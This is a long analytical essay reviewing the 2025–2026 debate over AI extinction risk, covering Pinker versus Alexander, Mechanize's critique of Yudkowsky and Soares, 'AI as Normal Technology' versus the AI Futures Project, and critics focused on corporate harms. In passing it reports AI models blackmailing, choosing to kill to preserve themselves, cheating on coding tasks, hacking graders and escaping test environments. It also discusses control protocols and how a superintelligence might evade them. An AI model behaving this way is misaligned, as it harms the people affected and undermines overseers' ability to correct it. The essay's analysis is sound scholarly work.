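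Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point such systems will surpass people. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this," he wrote.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's predictions about AI. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker wrote of the AI of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations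 of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no reason for it to do so just below human ability.

Alexander then turned to the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that captures this overlap. He cited studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. He saw it in AI too, where the models that translate best also write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

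Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will surpass people. Even if intelligence is a set of mechanisms, as Pinker says, those mechanisms can improve together, so AI could overtake people at one skill after another. However, *g* only describes how abilities correlate. If one chimpanzee beats another at a puzzle, *g* helps predict which will do better at the next puzzle. It does not show how far the scale extends above humans, or how much power each step up would bring. AI skills may also rise together simply because each generation of models gets more data and computing power. The writer Richard Hanania, who discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale running from animals to machines.

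Alexander's reply does not answer Pinker's point about observation, since neither rats nor newer GPT models show how quickly a system could learn facts that nobody has measured. But that point refutes only the idea of an all-knowing machine, and the extinction argument requires only a superintelligence that knows enough to defeat people. MIRI already concedes that a superintelligence's experiments would take time.

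Pinker also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. The introduction to his earlier essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He attributes megalomania to natural selection in one species of primate. This resembles LeCun's objection about the drive to survive, and instrumental convergence is meant to answer both.

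In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker added that doom scenarios require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can remake the world but cannot work out what its users meant. This is a good objection to the paperclip story if the machine misunderstands its instructions, but not to MIRI's version, in which the machine understands them and pursues a different goal.

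On 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Four days later the literary scholar Hollis Robbins scored the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). According to Robbins, Pinker called probability estimates of doom "moods with decimal points" and argued that AI's reliance on chips and electricity made by people is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects that people will themselves give AI control over these supplies. This disagreement is easier to test than the one about the nature of intelligence, because anyone can see how much control companies and governments give to AI systems. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

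### Parables in place of data

The best-known statement of the other two complaints is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published a year earlier by the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and so has a stake in the outcome. The paper treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom and criticizes it for containing hardly any evidence. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is fiction, and one of its three parts is a story about an imaginary AI named Sable. The chapter on why training produces the wrong goals has an 800-word conversation between two aliens and another 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

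In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a more sympathetic reviewer agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but similarly finds that their book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

Critics can answer an argument by analogy with a different analogy that supports the opposite conclusion. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why chatbots that mostly seem to be trying to help should not give people hope. Soares answered with the analogy to human evolution, which Barnett and colleagues think is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains far less information than the brain. The human genome would fit in under a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify each one. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI models, adjusts every connection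 in the network directly.

They compare evolution to writing a program that trains a second program. The second program's quirks are naturally hard to predict from the first program's goal, but this shows little about training a network directly. They think the way a person learns is a closer parallel, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for." Someone raised in a culture that regards lending at interest as immoral, for example, will very probably come to regard it as immoral too.

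In a point-by-point reply to the essay, the LessWrong user S.K. objected that moral teaching often fails. Societies that condemned extramarital sex did not prevent it, and some men have murdered a pregnant girlfriend to avoid a scandal. These examples are closer to the extinction argument than the example of lending is, because they concern how people act under strong temptation rather than what they believe. But such murders are rare, so upbringing seems to work on most people most of the time. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many chances a superintelligence would get to misbehave and how bad a single failure would be.

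### What existing models show

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from real systems. They list six kinds of behavior that they think reveal "alien drives":

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
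- xAI's Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Some chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behavior, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They accept that such conduct is harmful but call it rare. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor enhancing human intelligence. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

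S.K. disputes the first part. GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, which few people would do. Grok's outburst reportedly followed an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made the better objection that the drives do not have to be alien, because one superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. This is hard to answer, since people with absolute power have often used it terribly. But a tyrant usually wants subjects, so an AI with human-like ambitions might be more likely to enslave people than to exterminate them.

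### Whether anything could count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues focus mainly on how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior by AI. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their real motives. Barnett and colleagues say anyone could reason this way about anything. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence.

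Yudkowsky himself has long defended the rule of probability that if observing something would make a theory more likely, failing to observe it must make the theory less likely. Anyone who counts blackmail in a test as evidence for alien drives must therefore count good behavior as evidence against them.

The two amounts need not be equal, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems have dangerous hidden goals. Suppose also that a certain kind of misconduct has a 10 percent chance of coming to light if they do, and a 1 percent chance if they do not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the misconduct raises the probability of hidden goals to

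(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 91 percent.

Not seeing it lowers the probability only to

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48 percent.

It can therefore be consistent to treat a few incidents of misconduct as strong evidence of dangerous goals and a great deal of good behavior as weak evidence against them, but only if the misconduct would be surprising in a system without such goals. Barnett and colleagues deny that it would be, because models that learned from human writing can be expected to copy human vices. If they are right, the incidents are weak evidence too, and Yudkowsky and Soares have only their theory to rely on.

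Some readers of the essay said that a theory is enough. One argued that the case for AI risk has to rest on logic, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but several premises in this argument are claims about what training does to a neural network, and those need evidence.

People have assessed the risk of disasters that they could not test. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the first atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) attributes their confidence to nuclear laws that were "straightforward and fairly well understood". Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a trained network will have. This is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain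 of extinction, but it also means that nobody can calculate a margin of safety.

The lack of a test matters most if engineers get only one attempt, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates AI that is too weak to kill everyone from AI that is strong enough. They point out that Microsoft would be difficult to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people observe problems and correct them. They add that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

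Yudkowsky and Soares answer with another parable. If people tried to enslave dragons, the adult dragons would roast those people however slowly the dragons had grown up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. S.K. adds a more practical reason for doubt, that no current model could survive on its own or take over, so none would gain anything by trying.

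The middle stage could still provide a partial test. If AI systems had many real chances to gain a little lasting power at low risk, and consistently passed them up, the theory that most of them want power would be less plausible. Defenders could reply that the systems were waiting for a better chance, but they would then have to explain why every system waited, since a system that waits risks being replaced by a newer model with different goals.

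### The chess master

A common answer to the charge of vagueness is that people can predict the outcome of a contest without predicting how it will unfold. Yudkowsky has used chess to make the point since at least 2008. An amateur playing a grandmaster cannot predict which moves will beat him, because if he could, he would play as well as the grandmaster. He can still be sure he will lose. In the same way, the argument goes, people who expect a superintelligence to win need not say which weapon it would use.

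The analogy does answer critics who demand an exact method of killing before they will take the argument seriously. In chess, however, the confidence comes from somewhere. Players earn ratings in games with definite results, and the Elo system turns the difference between two ratings, *D*, into an expected score for the stronger player:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Elo ratings predict a chess player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about 0.91, and one who is 800 points ahead about 0.99. A long run of losses by the favorite would show that the rating was wrong. The claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity can't be checked against a similar record, because no such contest has taken place.

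In chess, both sides also start with the same pieces. Even the best player cannot checkmate anyone with a lone king, because at some point skill stops making up for a lack of material. People begin with the power stations, factories and armies, so it matters how much an AI system would need and how it would get it. Chess also has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, whereas a clever plan in the real world can fail because of a fact that nobody knew. Finally, a chess opponent is trying to win, so the analogy assumes a war between people and a superintelligence and suggests only who would prevail.

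Experience with games does support one of the defenders' warnings. MIRI notes that within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A record of human victories is therefore poor evidence about the next contest if the other side is improving quickly.

### Grading the forecasts

Some people who fear a takeover have published dated predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. He was later the lead author of "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander among its writers. Both tell a story in stages, so readers can check them against events.

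| Scenario | Forecast | What has happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The largest training runs cost $100 million or more | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million in 2023 | Right |
| 2021 | The US restricts exports of AI chips | It did so in October 2022 | Right |
| 2021 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 | Too slow |
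| 2021 | Rival censors divide the internet into four ideological territories | No such division exists | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI agents are unreliable in mid-2025, but coding agents are already useful | This is a fair description of mid-2025 | Right |
| 2025 | AI makes a leading company's research progress 50 percent faster in early 2026 | Amodei dates a drastic speed-up to about the summer of 2026 | Roughly right, perhaps early |
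| 2025 | The stock market rises 30 percent in 2026 | The Dow Jones index rose a few percent by late November | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year | | Not yet due |
| 2025 | AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030, in one of two endings | | Not yet due |

This is a good record on capability, and Kokotajlo's errors on technical progress were not all overestimates. The forecasts about politics and markets were less accurate. In "AI 2027", a company discovers in January 2027 that its model is probably able to escape and copy itself. Real models had broken out of test environments by the summer of 2026, although getting out of a test is much easier than surviving undetected afterwards.

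The critics have a poorer record on capability. Pinker's doubts about GPT-3 and its successors did not hold up. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares saw further ahead than he did, and writes that "the least I can do is update." This partly answers Barnett and colleagues, who say that the pair never make clear predictions in advance. But predicting that AI would become powerful is different from predicting what it would do with its power. Barnett and colleagues made a fairly good prediction of the second kind in 2025, when they wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success. In the incident that alarmed Amodei a year later, the agents had tried to hack the grader scoring their work.

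The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. The evidence so far supports the forecasters more strongly on direction than on speed.

Pinker opens his November essay with the extermination scene from "AI 2027" and remarks that its authors' most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away. That year is their estimate for the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the passage he quotes dates the killing to mid-2030. The most likely single year for that arrival may also be unlikely. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less will name 2027 while expecting no such AI that year. The authors' median dates, by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later. If 2027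 ends without a superintelligence, that will count only modestly against their forecast.

The takeover prediction is harder to grade. In the extermination ending, the AI behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills everyone, so years of good behavior would be as consistent with this ending as with a good outcome. The scenario does have a date, and it will be wrong if people are alive and in charge in 2031. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim has no date and will remain untested unless someone builds a superintelligence.

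## The view that AI is a technology people can keep under control

The best-known alternative to the extinction argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025, two weeks after "AI 2027" came out. Unlike critics who doubted AI's abilities, and who have a poor record, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it is now. They argue that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

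"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as normal technology, predicts that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommends that people treat it that way. The prediction is about what the essay considers the median outcome, and the essay gives no probabilities for the alternatives. But someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone also expects people to survive in the median case. The essay therefore contradicts the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but it contradicts a moderate claim, such as a 5 percent chance, only if its arguments about control show that the chance is tiny.

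The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which disputes six of the essay's claims. These concern how quickly AI will spread, what limits its progress, whether superintelligence is possible, whether control is enough without alignment, and how to treat speculative or distant risks.

### Methods, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, which spread as people learn to use them and organizations adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide diffusion into two stages and list what slows each stage of the process.

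| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a product to a real task |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety concerns |
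| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is evidence about methods but only weak evidence about the later stages. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is not answering bar exam questions. Reliability is also a problem, because a system that gets nine cases in ten right may be useless if nobody can tell which one is wrong. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

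Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a health software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly engineers could expand road tests.

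Even a widely used product may add little to final output if it speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a company needs 100 days to release a program and spends 30 of them writing code. An AI that writes code ten times faster cuts the total to 73 days, so the company can release about 37 percent more programs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that were not the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made those parts efficient. The bottlenecks are often rules and institutions. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

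The AI Futures Project doubts that such limits will hold for long. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because AI learned inefficiently from its data. A reader replied that people may already have evolved skills, such as balance and steering, that a machine has to learn from nothing. Even if AI learned more efficiently, some delays would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new knowledge about medicine or economic policy to require experiments on people, which societies will not allow AI developers to scale up quickly.

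### How fast people are adopting AI

The AI Futures Project also thinks the essay relies on outdated examples. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a prediction tool had to buy it, install it and train its staff. Now a doctor can open a chatbot. The Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious institutions do.

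Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from relying on it. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The dispute is about facts, but survey results depend heavily on what counts as use, as the two figures for doctors show.

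The best-known estimate for the whole US economy dates from August 2024. About 40 percent of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, which raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI made an hour of work about 25 percent more productive, so even people who used it all day would have produced only a quarter more. Agents that work for hours without supervision could change this, and they also make the hours people spend using AI a poorer measure of its effect.

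Evidence from 2026 still fits the essay's economic predictions fairly well. In May the journalist Derek Thompson noted that GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Thompson also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said AI still could not perform, from start to finish, any job that existed in 2022.

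Meanwhile, AI's abilities were growing quickly. That same month, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900, supposedly from a single prompt. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they agreed there was increasing evidence that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

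Rapid technical progress with modest economic effects fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's scenario, which depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their own models immediately, and Amodei credits such use for much of the acceleration since the summer. That acceleration came after Thompson wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities.

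Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, also gives some reason to doubt that institutions will be careful. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, it documents the sale of overhyped AI to courts, employers and universities. The tools these institutions adopted were simple, as the essay says, but often bad.

### Capability and power

Slow adoption might only postpone a takeover, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate reason to think people will stay in control. They argue that the debate should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable.

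Narayanan and Kapoor break the path to disaster into several steps. An AI model becomes more capable, and a company turns it into a product. An organization deploys the product and gives it access to bank accounts, computer networks or machinery. The system then uses this power in ways nobody wants, and people cannot take the power back. They think people can interrupt this chain at many points by deciding not to deploy a system, limiting its access, or watching it and intervening.

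Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to produce a superintelligence, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system and it could not remove them just by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

A highly capable system might get around those limits by persuading people to lift them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance plays such a large part in these tasks that the best people, working in teams with simple tools, already do nearly as well as possible.

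The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be near the present human level. Selected "superforecasters" outperformed the professional pundits who might have seemed in 1980 to be as good as forecasters could get, and teams of superforecasters did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, because better tools raise human performance too. Future contests between AI and trained people can test their prediction. But a system would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to gain control if companies gave it control simply because it was useful.

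The dispute about whether "superintelligence" makes sense is partly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Pinker, deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies with a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Length, weight and volume can rank objects differently, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it does not undermine the distinction between capability and power.

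Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not more intelligent than people with AI to help them. This comparison is reassuring only if the AI is really helping. The AI Futures Project warns that if the attackers' and the defenders' systems are both misaligned, there may be no defense. In its scenario, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

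### Control without alignment

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They note that this claim barely overlaps with their economic argument, so a person can accept either without the other. Thompson, for instance, finds them persuasive about jobs but is much more worried about safety. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that their methods of control would work.

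Most of these methods come from ordinary engineering. Auditing means testing a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring means watching it as it runs and stepping in when it behaves unexpectedly. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that books travel might get a low-limit payment card but no access to the payroll.

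*AI as Normal Technology* also lists fail-safes, circuit breakers and formal verification as means of control. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, as when a railway signal turns red if its power fails. A circuit breaker stops a system when some measurement crosses a set limit. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property, such as never writing to a protected file.

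These methods work even if nobody knows what a system's goals are, and they do not require a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring constant approval would either lead people to approve actions without checking them or make a product too slow to compete.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment has made chatbots less harmful but doubt that it can prevent misuse, because a model often lacks the context to judge a request. The same email could be an honest message or part of a fraud. Giving the model access to a user's private data would help distinguish the two, but would violate the principle of least privilege. They would rather rely on downstream defenses, such as email filters and browser warnings.

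The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to the human level. In the version of "AI 2027" where humanity survives, even a mediocre control system gives people more time. But the project expects such methods to fail against a superintelligence, which it compares to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. The comparison comes from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and everyone else. A good password stops most criminals but not Mossad. Intelligence agencies also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is an alignment problem.

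No test on present systems can fully show whether people could control a much more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that any system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions. That would catch a system that was clumsy or took instructions too literally, but perhaps not the kind that MIRI fears, which would wait for a chance to seize power. Least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires, is more useful against that kind because it leaves fewer such chances. It also makes agents less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to relax it.

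People can decide how much power to grant an AI system, but they also have to enforce that decision. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 show that a system can sometimes gain access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this kind of incident in a September essay.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy proposal is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to Thompson, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands, as treaties have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

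Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck because its core techniques are widely known. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure but think they do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license models and restrict downloads, and the rules would have to become stricter as AI improved. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, this defense could fail all at once, and a society that had neglected other protections would suffer more.

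Narayanan and Kapoor model resilience on computer security. Automated tools that anyone can download have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Brian Jackson separately argues in RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

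Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They expect a difficult transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies and companies to work together, and that the US government is not known for doing this well.

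The AI Futures Project finds surprising the claim that a wider spread of AI would make a crisis easier to manage. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone, because it expects those companies to be the first to build AI with dangerous abilities.

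The two policies are partly compatible. A delay of a few months can give defenders time to fix their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help in this way. Their case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks and other harms that leave people able to respond. It is weaker for a superintelligence takeover, because people could not recover if it killed them or permanently took away their power to act.

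### Speculative and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and research could reveal whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers said in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense, because the uncertainty about it comes mostly from how unpredictable events are. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative danger they discuss.

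The AI Futures Project disputes this distinction because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and facts that nobody yet knows could settle that question too. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take other uncertain harms seriously, such as the erosion of social trust. It compares their attitude to that of people who dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic in early 2020 because the prediction rested on unproven assumptions.

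Astronomers did not ignore the asteroid's 2 percent risk, which shows that a speculative risk can still deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty about such risks a major goal, but they oppose drastic restrictions in the meantime. The practical dispute is over how much to restrict AI while the risks remain uncertain.

The two sides also disagree about how far ahead to plan. Narayanan and Kapoor compare preparing for what comes after their scenario to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They have given no date, but the AI Futures Project guesses that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. It replies that people now regret that earlier generations did not act sooner on climate change or antibiotic resistance. It still considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", because both sides support transparency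 rules, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.

### What "normal" means

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "normal" in the essay's title. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it does not mean mundane or predictable. Chatbots have already had effects that surprised most observers, including cases of "AI psychosis". They write that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but it would not have signaled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. Their central claim, which they call very weak and almost a tautology, is that a long chain of causes separates a new AI ability from its effects on society, so people have many opportunities to shape those effects.

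A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Both objections are mostly to the word "normal", since a change can be gradual and still be enormous. A different title would not settle the dispute with the AI Futures Project, which is about whether human institutions could restrain a system far more capable than people.

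Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is weak enough to be hard to test. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect support for their view, since it concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities. This is consistent, but it invites a version of the complaint critics make about predictions of doom, that they cannot be proved wrong. Their predictions about persuasion and forecasting can be, however. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into a warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They say that if AI developed those abilities, their claims about outside barriers would come under much more strain. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" and not just in the details.

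## The view that present harms and corporate power matter more

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on existing institutions to keep AI under control, but another group of critics is more concerned with who owns it. They argue that AI companies are already hurting people, that the companies' money and influence make the harm hard to stop, and that talk of extinction helps the companies by drawing attention away from it. Many of these critics do not offer a lower estimate of the risk of extinction, because they think the public is debating the wrong question.

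### The position

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, lost her job at Google in 2020 over a paper about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism, as Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the ambition to build AGI to a group of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they call by the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres argue that this ambition is rooted in the 20th-century eugenics movement, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to make safe.

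Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it cannot show that a prediction is false. R. A. Fisher was a eugenicist, and his statistical methods still work. Gebru and Torres's proposal about defined tasks is more useful. A program that only reads X-rays is unlikely to take over the world, so people who fear extinction could support the proposal too.

In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe people who fear AI and people who promote it as "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. This description fits Altman better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to forbid superintelligence and so can hardly think it inevitable. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026)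 recommends the book to readers alarmed by the September warnings. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has long called AI a surveillance technology, because it depends on data and computing power that a few companies built up by tracking people for advertisers.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He points out that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, while workers under algorithmic surveillance still depend on inadequate laws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eleven months before the essay came out, which weakens the American example. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to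 regulate present harms.

The worry that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms predates the current alarm. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a global priority would take attention and money from problems such as biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They did not want research on extinction to stop. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction.

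In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that asking whether executives believe their own warnings is a waste of time. Sincere or not, the warnings are, in Lennard's view, a convenient way to avoid talking about data centers and AI weapons, and they came just as opposition to data centers was growing across party lines. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Coxon had resigned a few days earlier, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

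Some of these critics reject the extinction argument itself. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour writes that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as if it had a goal, but he argues that this only describes its behavior and cannot make it want further things, such as staying switched on. However, MIRI's argument requires only that a system plan ahead as Stockfish does, whether or not anyone calls the result a goal.

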